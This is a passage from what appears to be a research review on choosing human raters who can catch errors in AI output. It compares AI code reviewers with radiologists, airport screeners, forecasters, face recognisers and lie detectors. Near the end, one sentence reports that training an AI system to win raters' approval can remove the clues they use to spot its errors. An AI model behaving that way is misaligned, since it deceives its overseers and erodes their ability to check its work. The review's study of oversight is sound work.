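|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. That gives a d' of about 1.15 and a c of about 0.8, which means they leaned toward accepting changes. Even so, false alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use, where most changes are correct. Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that rate, roughly half of the AI reviewers' rejections would be false alarms. The best settings should do better than this average, and newer models will probably improve on them.

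Someone therefore has to decide which reported bugs are real. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real. AI suggestions for improving code also have to be sorted. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

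This reply to the objection has limits, because AI can do some of the sorting too. If a reviewer claims that −5 days produces a negative price, a program can confirm it by running that case. A company could require its AI reviewers to include such a demonstration with every report, which would leave people far fewer reports to judge.

The harder disputes are about what the software should do. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the experiment no longer supports the conclusion that high effort catches more errors than low effort. The researchers changed 11 of the 90 labels after rechecking them, with the first author making the final decision. Most of the AI reviewers' false alarms were about behaviour that the official solution shared, so some may have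 been fair criticisms of both the change and the official solution.

Knowledge of the field matters here as well. *The Specification as Quality Gate* also tested bugs that break an industry convention. In one, the code scheduled aircraft maintenance only after both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, when either should have been enough. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. An aircraft engineer with modest programming skill might catch that maintenance bug more reliably than an excellent programmer who had never worked on aircraft.

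So the objection is strong against hiring people to find textbook bugs, but much weaker against choosing them for their ability to judge disputed reports and recognise violations of a field's rules. Companies may also need fewer such people. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that AI review every change and that one responsible person decide which changes need human review. A mistake by that person could let a bug through with no further human check, so it matters more who is chosen.

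A suitable selection test would give candidates a mix of real and mistaken bug reports and measure how well they tell the two apart (d'). It could use Shen and colleagues' 90 changes, especially any wrong ones that every model accepted.

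## Records and tests from professions that look for rare faults

Most experiments on reading and code review gave each person too few errors to show who was reliably good at finding them. Radiologists, airport screeners and factory inspectors judge far more items, most of which have no faults, and researchers have studied how individuals in these jobs differ for decades. The records from one European airport cover more than a million planted faults.

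### Radiologists who diagnose more and still miss more

A radiologist who often diagnoses pneumonia may be good at seeing it, may diagnose it on weaker evidence, or may just get sicker patients. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) separated these explanations using more than 4 million potential cases from the US Veterans Health Administration. The choice of radiologist depended mostly on who was on duty, so patients were assigned almost at random, and each radiologist at a hospital should have had about the same share of patients with pneumonia. They counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient turned out to have it within days.

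If radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. Two hypothetical radiologists show what a difference in skill looks like:

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50 | 50 |
| Patients diagnosed | 70 | 100 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.2% | 6.8% |
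| Sensitivity (d') | 2.70 | 2.01 |

B diagnoses more patients than A and still misses more cases, which a lower threshold alone can't explain. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in the real records. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where two of the researchers are senior fellows, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in radiologists' missed cases and 39% of the variation in how often they diagnosed pneumonia.

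Less skilled radiologists also seem to have lower thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. In the researchers' model, this is sensible because missing pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy patient, so a radiologist who struggles to tell sick patients from healthy ones should err towards treatment. If a hospital told everyone to diagnose at the same rate, its weaker radiologists would miss even more cases. Similarly, a rater who flags too much may miss more errors if told to flag less.

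The exact percentages depend on the model, because the records don't show which of the diagnosed patients really had pneumonia. The researchers had to estimate the total number of ill patients, whereas the table uses an assumed number. But the finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more doesn't depend on that estimate.

A software company could copy this design without planting any bugs. It would assign code changes to reviewers at random, then count how many of each reviewer's approved changes later failed. Bugs that nobody noticed would go uncounted, but random assignment should spread them evenly across reviewers' workloads.

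### Who gains from AI assistance

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied how 140 radiologists performed with and without an AI system on 15 chest X-ray tasks. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition on a scale from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance between each estimate and a reference value. Individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points without AI. With AI help, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

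Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited. The researchers combined all three in a model and used it to divide the radiologists into two groups. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other group improved by 0.09.

There did seem to be real differences to predict. After the researchers adjusted each person's result towards the average to allow for luck, the half who gained most still improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

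In these data, Yu and colleagues found no clear evidence that weaker radiologists gain more from AI. When they measured unassisted error on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unassisted error went with about 0.3 points more improvement. But improvement is unassisted error minus assisted error, so bad luck without AI makes a radiologist look both less skilled and more helped by AI, which is another example of regression to the mean. A company that wants to know which raters benefit from AI help, or from a course, also needs to measure initial error and improvement on separate sets of cases.

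Radiologists' accuracy without AI predicted their accuracy with it. Those who were most accurate without AI had an average error of about 8 points when they used it, compared with about 15 for the least accurate. An employer could test candidates without AI and expect a similar ranking when they use it, at least for work like this.

The AI's mistakes had a much larger effect than any of the radiologists' characteristics. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference value, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, although such predictions were very rare. The direction of the AI's mistake also mattered. Radiologists' error rose by about 3 points when the AI overstated a probability by 20 to 40 points, but fell by nearly 3 points when it understated one by the same amount.

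Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this difference. The AI can overstate a probability by 80 points only when the condition is unlikely, so the two kinds of mistake occur in different kinds of cases. The study also does not show whether some radiologists consistently resist the AI's mistakes, the skill that matters most for people who check AI output.

In a closely related experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. So people can underuse an AI system's advice overall and still follow some of its worst mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would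 usually do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

### A selection test for airport screeners

Airport screening is the clearest example of an employer testing job applicants for the ability to spot hidden faults. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test contains 256 X-ray images of bags, half of which include a gun or a knife. Candidates see each image for four seconds and decide whether the bag is safe. To make weapons harder or easier to see, the designers varied the weapon's angle, how much other objects cover it, and how full the bag is. They chose guns and knives because untrained people already know their shapes, and removed colour because it mainly helps experts.

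A second test, the Prohibited Items Test, measures knowledge instead. It shows explosives, chemicals and other forbidden items in clear view for up to ten seconds, so someone who misses one probably doesn't know what it looks like. *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement* (Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer, 2005) compared 134 working screeners with 134 novices. The screeners did much better on the knowledge test but only slightly better on the object test. The researchers concluded that the object test measures visual abilities that experience does little to change.

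That conclusion is plausible, but the groups differed in age as well as experience. The novices were men averaging 23 years old, while the screeners were men and women averaging 41. If these visual abilities decline with age, the comparison would understate how much the screeners had learned on the job.

The object test is very reliable. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) report values between 0.89 and 0.97 on a standard measure of internal consistency, and above 0.77 when they split the test in half. Among 86 screeners, test scores had a correlation of 0.41 with detection of fictional threats over 17 months of ordinary work. Scores on the knowledge test had a stronger correlation, 0.54, but an employer can't sensibly use that test on applicants who haven't learned what a bomb looks like in an X-ray.

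Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired with the object test and 453 hired without it. About a year after starting, the first group did considerably better on the knowledge test, even though the second group had worked for almost ten years on average. Adjusting for age and experience shrank the difference, but it remained significant.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the airport did not assign applicants to the two hiring procedures at random. The screeners hired with the test were 14 years younger on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 31% of the others. The adjustment for experience is also doubtful, because everyone in the first group had about one year of experience and everyone in the second had at least two, so the groups had no screeners with equal experience to compare.

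In *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners*, CASRA, a Zurich research centre, now markets the test to organisations that hire screeners. Schwaninger, who helped develop the test, is affiliated with CASRA, so an independent trial would be valuable. It could involve testing all applicants, hiring some without looking at their scores, and checking whether the scores predicted how well they later detected real objects.

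### Threats inserted into live work

The 17 months of job data came from *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One Year Later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Threat image projection is the closest long-running equivalent to gold questions for AI raters.

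Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They split each person's results at random and compared the halves. Reliability rose with the number of threats almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. These are the average numbers of threats a screener had to see in six months for a given reliability:

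| Reliability | Projected threats needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

The measure became less reliable as the screeners' scores improved. In the first six months, 93 threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw in that period. By then the average catch rate had risen above 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the stored images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

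Even before that, the differences in skill were probably modest. If the average catch rate was about 90%, a reliability of 0.7 with 125 threats implies a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points in true catch rates, compared with 16 to 18 points in the earlier calculations for *BMJ* reviewers and programmers. Selection, training and regular feedback may have left few weak performers at the airport, and the projected threats may also have been easy to spot.

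These scores are related to how well screeners catch real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. A screener whose score on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, which would turn a 79% chance into about 85%. In an earlier study of two other datasets, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between results on projected threats and covert tests in one dataset and no correlation in the other.

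The airport's system recorded catches and misses but no usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistakes. A screener could therefore have improved their score by stopping more bags. Some systems instead insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so the airport can measure false alarms too.

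### What general tests say about inspectors

Industrial psychologists have looked for the traits of a good inspector for even longer, with little success. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the research from the 1950s onwards in *Visual inspection* (2012). *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises the findings. Error rates of 20% to 30% were common, inspectors missed faults more often than they raised false alarms, and individuals differed greatly. No fault was caught by every inspector. Detection also varied over time, which limits what any single test can predict.

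See, Drury and colleagues (2017) report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that nobody has found a set of traits that adequately explains the differences between inspectors. One of them, Ann Speed, led seven studies of more than 1,000 US airport screeners in conditions close to those of a real checkpoint. Differences between people often had a much larger effect than anything the researchers changed in the experiments. Speed's team tried to explain accuracy with tests of visual search, mental rotation, general intelligence and eyesight, and with age and gender. None of these, alone or combined, explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy "in any reasonable sample size".

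Four percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. If an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on such a test, the hires' average job performance would be about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. With the X-Ray Object Recognition Test's correlation of 0.41, the gain would be about 0.72. That test probably predicts performance better because it resembles the job. Similarly, among Baum and colleagues' code reviewers, success at finding other bugs was a better predictor of success at finding delocalised bugs than working memory was.

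Other evidence on general tests is more encouraging. The makers of the object test say in CASRA's *Science Security* (2020) that logical thinking, spatial imagination and the ability to separate a figure from its background all correlate with detection in cabin baggage. In *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, Leach and Morris (1998) found error rates of 47% for inspection by eye and 24% for a magnetic method. Accuracy correlated strongly with scores on two general tests, one of visual search and one of finding simple shapes hidden in complex figures. It was unrelated to diving experience, inspection qualifications or age.

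Speed's team also tried the hidden-figures test, without success. The test may work better for weld inspectors than for luggage screeners, or some of the stronger results may have come from luck. In a group of 20 people, a correlation of 0.44 or more in either direction occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so researchers who try many tests are likely to find a few.

Gallwey, who studied selection tests for inspectors in the early 1980s, later worked with Drury on how inspection tasks differ. Their *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) varied the number of fault types that people had to look for and whether each type had its own standard of acceptability. More fault types mainly made the search harder, while different standards mainly affected the decision about what to reject. A person can be good at searching and poor at deciding, or the reverse, so a test of visual search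 may be a poor predictor of performance in a job where the hard part is deciding whether a scratch matters.

Accuracy also depends on the type of fault. In an experiment at five US nuclear weapons sites, See had experienced inspectors examine 100 small pieces of metal foil. In preliminary results, their accuracy ranged from about 10% for some defects to about 90% for others. Inspectors could therefore rank very differently on two tests with the same number of defects if one contained mostly creases and the other mostly tears. See planned to report only group results, as many employers would, so the study adds little to what we know about individuals.

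### Long shifts and rare targets

People also find it hard to sustain attention, which psychologists call *vigilance*, when looking for something that almost never appears. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), performance often falls within the first 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. In a study that used projected threats, screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when their workload was high. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

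Rarity itself causes misses, even in short sessions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images:

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

This is the *prevalence effect*. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people usually catch fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. They seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and to give up sooner when they don't see one. Some misses in simple laboratory tasks are hasty key presses, which people correct if they get the chance.

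The rarity of each type of target matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a luggage-screening game with 78 prohibited items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In laboratory searches, inserting known targets with feedback mainly helped people find the kind of target inserted. Planting common errors in raters' work may therefore do little to keep them alert to unusual ones.

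A test in which half the items are flawed can choose the wrong people for work in which few are. Suppose candidate C recognises 90% of the errors in items examined properly, and candidate D recognises 80%. Both examine every test item properly, so C scores higher. In the job, only 2% of items are flawed, and after long runs of sound ones C examines 60% of items properly and D examines 90%. C now catches 54% of the errors and D catches 72%. Telling C to flag more items would not fix this, because C does not notice the missed errors.

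Testing everyone at the true error rate would solve the problem but takes a lot of material. At the European airport, where 2.9% of images contained a projected threat, a screener had to examine about 4,300 bags to see 125 threats. That is feasible when each bag takes a few seconds, but 4,300 medical questions would take about a year of full-time work at the pace of the clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study. An employer could instead use a balanced test to measure how well candidates recognise errors, then plant occasional errors in their ordinary work to learn whether they keep looking.

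### From X-rays to arguments and code

Random assignment, split samples and the Spearman–Brown formula work equally well for arguments and code, because they do not depend on what people are inspecting. The division between searching and deciding probably applies too. Drury's model of these two stages fitted both catches and false alarms well in nearly all of 11 sets of inspection data. A code reviewer also has to find a suspicious line and then decide whether it is wrong. If an AI system does most of the searching, the employer should test candidates mainly on the deciding.

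The visual abilities that screeners use are a poor guide to skill at catching AI errors. A screener knows roughly what a gun looks like and only has to find it, but the fault in the vacation program that Braz and colleagues tested was a missing lower limit on the number of days, which a reviewer could not see on the screen. Skill at recognising a rotated knife in four seconds has no obvious counterpart in reading a medical argument for half an hour. The time limits from vigilance research are equally hard to apply, because a reader who works through an argument step by step has more to do than someone who waits for a signal.

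It is less clear what happens when flawed arguments become rare. Raters may search less thoroughly, as people do when screening luggage. The careless approvals that Mitchell and colleagues describe in users of AI agents would fit that pattern. But in the experiment on fake IDs, rarity changed people's thresholds and not their d'. Psychologists have also found an opposite effect, *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people broaden a category as clear examples become scarce. A rater who rarely sees a seriously misleading argument might start to flag mildly one-sided ones. Cox examines whether feedback helps explain why rarity has these different effects.

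Researchers could give the same raters two sets of arguments, one with errors in half the items and one with errors in 2%. If the raters who did best on the first set also did best on the second, employers could rely on much shorter tests.

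## Groups of exceptional judges: forecasters, face recognisers and lie detectors

Inspection records show that people differ in skill, but they reveal little about the few best. Psychologists have looked for such people among forecasters, face recognisers and lie detectors. In a large group, somebody can come first by luck, so a high score is weak evidence of skill until the same person does well again on new material.

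### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, such as a fatal clash in the South China Sea, and usually learned the outcome within a year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the winning team, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of online volunteers.

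The tournament used the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32, which was about the middle of the field. In the second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and the best forecaster scored 0.14.

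Each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. Among all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, although regression to the mean would be expected to lower their accuracy.

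The 70% is higher than the correlation would suggest. If scores were normally distributed and correlated at 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again, compared with 2% by luck alone. The special teams may explain much of the gap. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams outperformed every other group, and their members were more likely to share news and question one another. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". To separate the two effects, a project could leave a random half of its top performers to work alone for a year.

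The best forecasters scored higher than the others on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time thinking about their forecasts and updating them. A model that combined such variables had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, about the same as the correlation for the previous year's results. But the model also included training, teamwork and how people behaved during the tournament, which an employer can't know about an applicant. Tetlock has said that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo could not find data for this claim or an explanation of how Tetlock measured that commitment.

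Training also improved accuracy in all four years. The project gave a randomly chosen group a module that took about an hour to read and covered probability, common biases and the use of comparison classes (asking how often similar events have happened before). The trained group made more predictions per question, so part of the gain came from extra effort, though Kokotajlo reports a direct effect of training as well. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts.

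Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, which seems to mean their Brier scores were 23% lower. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

The superforecasters are the best precedent for the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped to find. People who were accurate on geopolitical questions about one topic tended to be accurate on other topics too. But a forecaster works out a probability from evidence, whereas a rater often starts from someone else's polished answer. Recchia and colleagues' best web searchers worked without seeing the AI's answer, and it is unclear whether they would have done as well after reading it.

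### Super-recognisers and AI-generated faces

*Super-recognisers* are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* puts them at 1% to 2% of the population. Researchers identify them with memory tests for newly learned faces and matching tests, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person.

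Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, required super-recognisers to score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three such tests, and at least 1.5 above it on a fourth if they had taken one. About 2.3% of people score that high on any one of the three. If scores depended only on luck, about 12 people in a million would score that high on all three. At that rate, it would take about 24 million test-takers to produce the study's 283 super-recognisers, so luck can't explain the group.

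Consistent scores across several tests don't quite show that an ability is stable over the years, and Gray and colleagues did not repeat the screening tests. Their experiments are still a kind of retest, because participants were screened first and then given a new task. As a group, super-recognisers have also done better than ordinary people at recognising partly covered faces and at detecting realistic masks and digitally altered photographs. The Glasgow Face Matching Test, one of the screening tests, is too easy to distinguish among the best performers, and specialists no longer recommend it for this purpose.

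In the main experiment, participants saw 80 real faces and 80 made by StyleGAN3, an AI image generator, and had up to ten seconds to call each one "real" or "not real". In a second experiment, other participants saw a real face and an AI-generated face side by side and picked the one that wasn't real. Some groups first had about five minutes of training. They saw six AI-generated faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the faulty ones again.

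| | Super-recognisers, untrained | Controls, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained | Controls, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces identified | 41% | 31% | 64% | 51% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.02 | −0.49 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Right answers with two faces side by side | 54% | 42% | 64% | 48% |

The controls were paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Without training, their d' was below zero, meaning they judged AI faces to be real more often than real faces. One explanation is that AI generators produce unusually average faces, which look familiar. Untrained super-recognisers didn't show this bias, but they couldn't tell AI faces from real ones either. After training, super-recognisers could do so to a modest extent, while controls only reached chance.

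Gray and colleagues found no significant difference in how much training helped super-recognisers and controls. They infer that the super-recognisers' advantage doesn't come from spotting faults in the image, because people who already used those clues should have gained less from learning about them. Working more carefully doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. Super-recognisers took longer than the paid controls, but unpaid volunteers with ordinary face recognition took just as long as the super-recognisers and scored no better than the paid controls.

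The effect of training is a little less certain, because the trained and untrained participants were separate samples, without random assignment. In the main experiment, the researchers excluded 30% of the untrained super-recognisers for failing attention checks, compared with 8% of the trained ones. However, the trained super-recognisers had scored slightly lower on some of the screening tests, so greater natural ability can't explain their better results.

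A good memory for faces is only a rough guide to who can spot AI faces. Even among the untrained super-recognisers, d' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.63. With 160 faces per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2. That implies a reliability of around 0.9 within the session, so a short test with AI faces would identify good detectors more directly than any test of face memory. The researchers haven't published results from a second session, which would show whether the same people score highest again.

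The advantage also depends on the technology. Gray and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by James Dunn's group, super-recognisers performed better than chance on faces from the previous version of the generator. In a study of deepfake videos, super-recognisers did no better than other people. An employer who had selected super-recognisers using the older faces would have found them guessing on the newer ones until someone showed them what to look for.

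Training people to spot visible faults will probably become less useful as generators stop making them. Other clues may last longer. Clare Sutherland, who led the British part of a separate training study, says in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that AI faces tend to look less emotional than real ones. All participants in that study improved after learning about such differences, and the best came close to perfect scores. Gray and colleagues cite another training method whose effect lasted at least 20 days, but did no follow-up of their own.

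### Readers who recognise AI-written text

Most people are poor at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies with accuracies such as 50% to 58% for stories, news and recipes, where guessing would give 50%. In one of these studies, 203 people recruited online correctly judged 57% of news articles but 78% of social media comments.

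Wang and colleagues tested 19 people who research language models or work with them, each in their native language. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, their accuracy averaged 87.6%. Their familiarity with AI writing may explain the high accuracy, but the researchers did not give the same texts to people without it. Most of the tests were also fairly easy, because annotators saw a human text and an AI text together and had to say which was which. The one annotator who judged single Arabic tweets was right 50.1% of the time, and another who judged pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts was right 50.7% of the time.

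These results don't show that some experts are exceptional, because most datasets had only one annotator. Five people annotated the Chinese question-and-answer texts, but they all scored between 99% and 100%, too close together to rank. Japanese news and Kazakh Wikipedia texts were harder, with average accuracies of 86.4% and 79.7%, but only two people judged each. The study is better evidence that experienced people can learn the signs of AI writing than that some of them have an unusual talent for it.

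Recognising that an AI wrote something is also a different task from finding a mistake in it, since both AI-written and human-written proofs can be right or wrong. The clues used for the two tasks may even conflict. Wang and colleagues' annotators found that human writing contained more exact numbers, names, dates and references, while AI writing was more generic. An invented citation adds this kind of detail, so it could make a reader who relied on that clue less suspicious. An employer who wants people to check AI output already knows that an AI wrote it and doesn't need them to detect that.

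### The search for lie-detection wizards

Experiments on lie detection resemble those on AI errors in some ways. People watch or listen to true and false statements, and the experimenter knows which are true. Bond and DePaulo (2008) combined 247 samples, totalling 12,704 judges and 6,060 people telling truths or lies, and looked for lasting differences between the judges. A later study, *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, also found no individual differences, and it describes the three signs of such differences that Bond and DePaulo looked for.

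The first was consistency within a test, but estimates of reliability were only 0.13 and 0.22. If the average score is 50% and someone scores 80%, the best forecast of that person's next score is 54% with a reliability of 0.13 and 57% with a reliability of 0.22. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that a test with a reliability of 0.13 would have to be about 27 times as long to reach 0.8.

Bond and DePaulo also found that judges differed less in ability than in how readily they believe people. Ability also varied less than how honest speakers seem and how easily their lies can be detected. Accuracy on truths was not positively correlated with accuracy on lies, as it would be if judges differed in skill rather than just in suspicion.

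A few people could still be exceptional at detecting lies even if average accuracy is near chance. Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, and Maureen O'Sullivan believed they had found some. In *Wizards of Lie Detection*, Ekman describes showing tens of thousands of people, many from law enforcement and national security agencies, videos of ten speakers, half of whom were lying. About 5% did better than chance. To count as an expert, a person had to score at least 80% on two of three tests. O'Sullivan later put the number of experts at 50.

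Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection “Wizards”*, objected that chance could explain these results. Someone who guesses on ten statements has a 56 in 1,024 chance, or 5.5%, of getting at least eight right. So if "better than chance" meant eight out of ten, people who were all guessing would produce about the same 5% as Ekman's.

Now suppose that 10,000 people guess their way through three such tests:

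| Result | Expected number of guessers |
|---|---|
| At least 80% on the first test | 547 |
| At least 80% on two or more of the three tests | 86 |
| At least 80% on all three tests | 1 or 2 |

The list of 50 experts would then be no surprise. If everyone had the same slight ability, with a 55% chance of judging each statement correctly, about 278 people would qualify. If fewer people took all three tests, the expected number would fall sharply, to about one among 100 guessers. But if those 100 had been invited to continue because they did well on the first test, about 11 would pass at least one of the other two and so qualify. Ruling out luck therefore requires knowing how many people took each test and how they came to take it.

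O'Sullivan rejected the conclusion that the experts were statistical flukes, arguing that their scores were at least two standard deviations above the mean. This is weak evidence against chance, because a score of eight out of ten is already 1.9 standard deviations above the average for guessing.

A better argument is that the experts came disproportionately from certain groups. None was a college student, although O'Sullivan and Ekman had tested thousands of them. Students should pass by luck as often as anyone else. If 2,000 students had guessed their way through all three tests, about 17 should have qualified, and finding none would be very unlikely. But if only a few students went beyond the first test, finding none would be unremarkable, so the argument depends on the same missing counts as the objection.

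Retesting would be more convincing than either argument, but the results so far are mixed. Two correctional officers who judged videotaped statements by parolees with over 80% accuracy in one assessment scored 90% in a second. If their first scores had been due to luck, their second scores would probably have been lower, so this is evidence for exceptional lie detectors, though from only two people.

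In early results described in Science News' *Deception Detection*, psychologist Aldert Vrij found no exceptional lie detectors among 35 police officers. The officers took four tests based on interviews with people who were lying or telling the truth, and 70% of their judgments were correct. No officer was consistently good or consistently bad, and none reached 80% overall. Vrij thinks the officers beat the usual laboratory average because the stakes are higher in real interrogations, which makes lies easier to notice.

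A handful of genuine experts could still exist, but an employer has little reason to look for them. With a reliability near 0.13, almost everyone who passed an ordinary screening test would have passed by luck.

### Conditions for finding a stable elite

The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions and two or more years of results for many of its forecasters. Researchers accept people as super-recognisers only after they excel on several tests. The lie-detection experts qualified on far fewer judgments, and ten statements per test leave too much to luck. A test of error-catching can include enough items to avoid this problem if the employer is willing to pay for them.

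The outcomes must also be clear. Everyone could eventually agree whether a forecast event had happened, and Gray and colleagues knew which faces came from a generator. We can be just as sure about a planted bug, but not about a disputed step in a research-level proof. If the answer key is based on expert opinion, the people ranked highest may be those who share the experts' views. Clear outcomes aren't enough by themselves, though, because lie-detection experiments have them too.

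People can judge well only if the material contains clues they can learn to use. Forecasters can compare an event with similar past events, and older image generators left faults in the faces they made. Many lies may offer no such reliable clues, in which case neither talent nor testing would help. A search can expose a source that an AI made up, but an AI's omission may leave no trace. Training an AI system to win approval can also remove the clues that raters use, as seems to have happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

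People usually need feedback to find those clues. Forecasters learned how each question turned out, and Gray and colleagues' trainees learned after each practice face whether they were right. A rater who approves a wrong answer may never hear about it, and so may repeat the mistake for years. If raters checked answers with known errors and promptly learned how they did, they would get some of the feedback the forecasters had, and an employer could see who improves.

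## Questionnaires and ability tests that try to predict the skill

A test with 80 planted errors can take a candidate days, while a questionnaire takes minutes and needs no new material. Employers could avoid most of that time and effort if people's answers about themselves, or their scores on a short reasoning test, predicted who catches errors. So far the short measures predict little, and researchers have seldom tested whether they predict the ability to reject wrong AI output.

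### What people say about their own skill

The easiest method is to ask candidates how good they are with AI. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy (knowledge of AI and how to use it) with their scores on an objective test. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At that correlation, the 10% of people who rated themselves highest would average only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean on the test, or 0.27 if the correlation were at the top of the interval.

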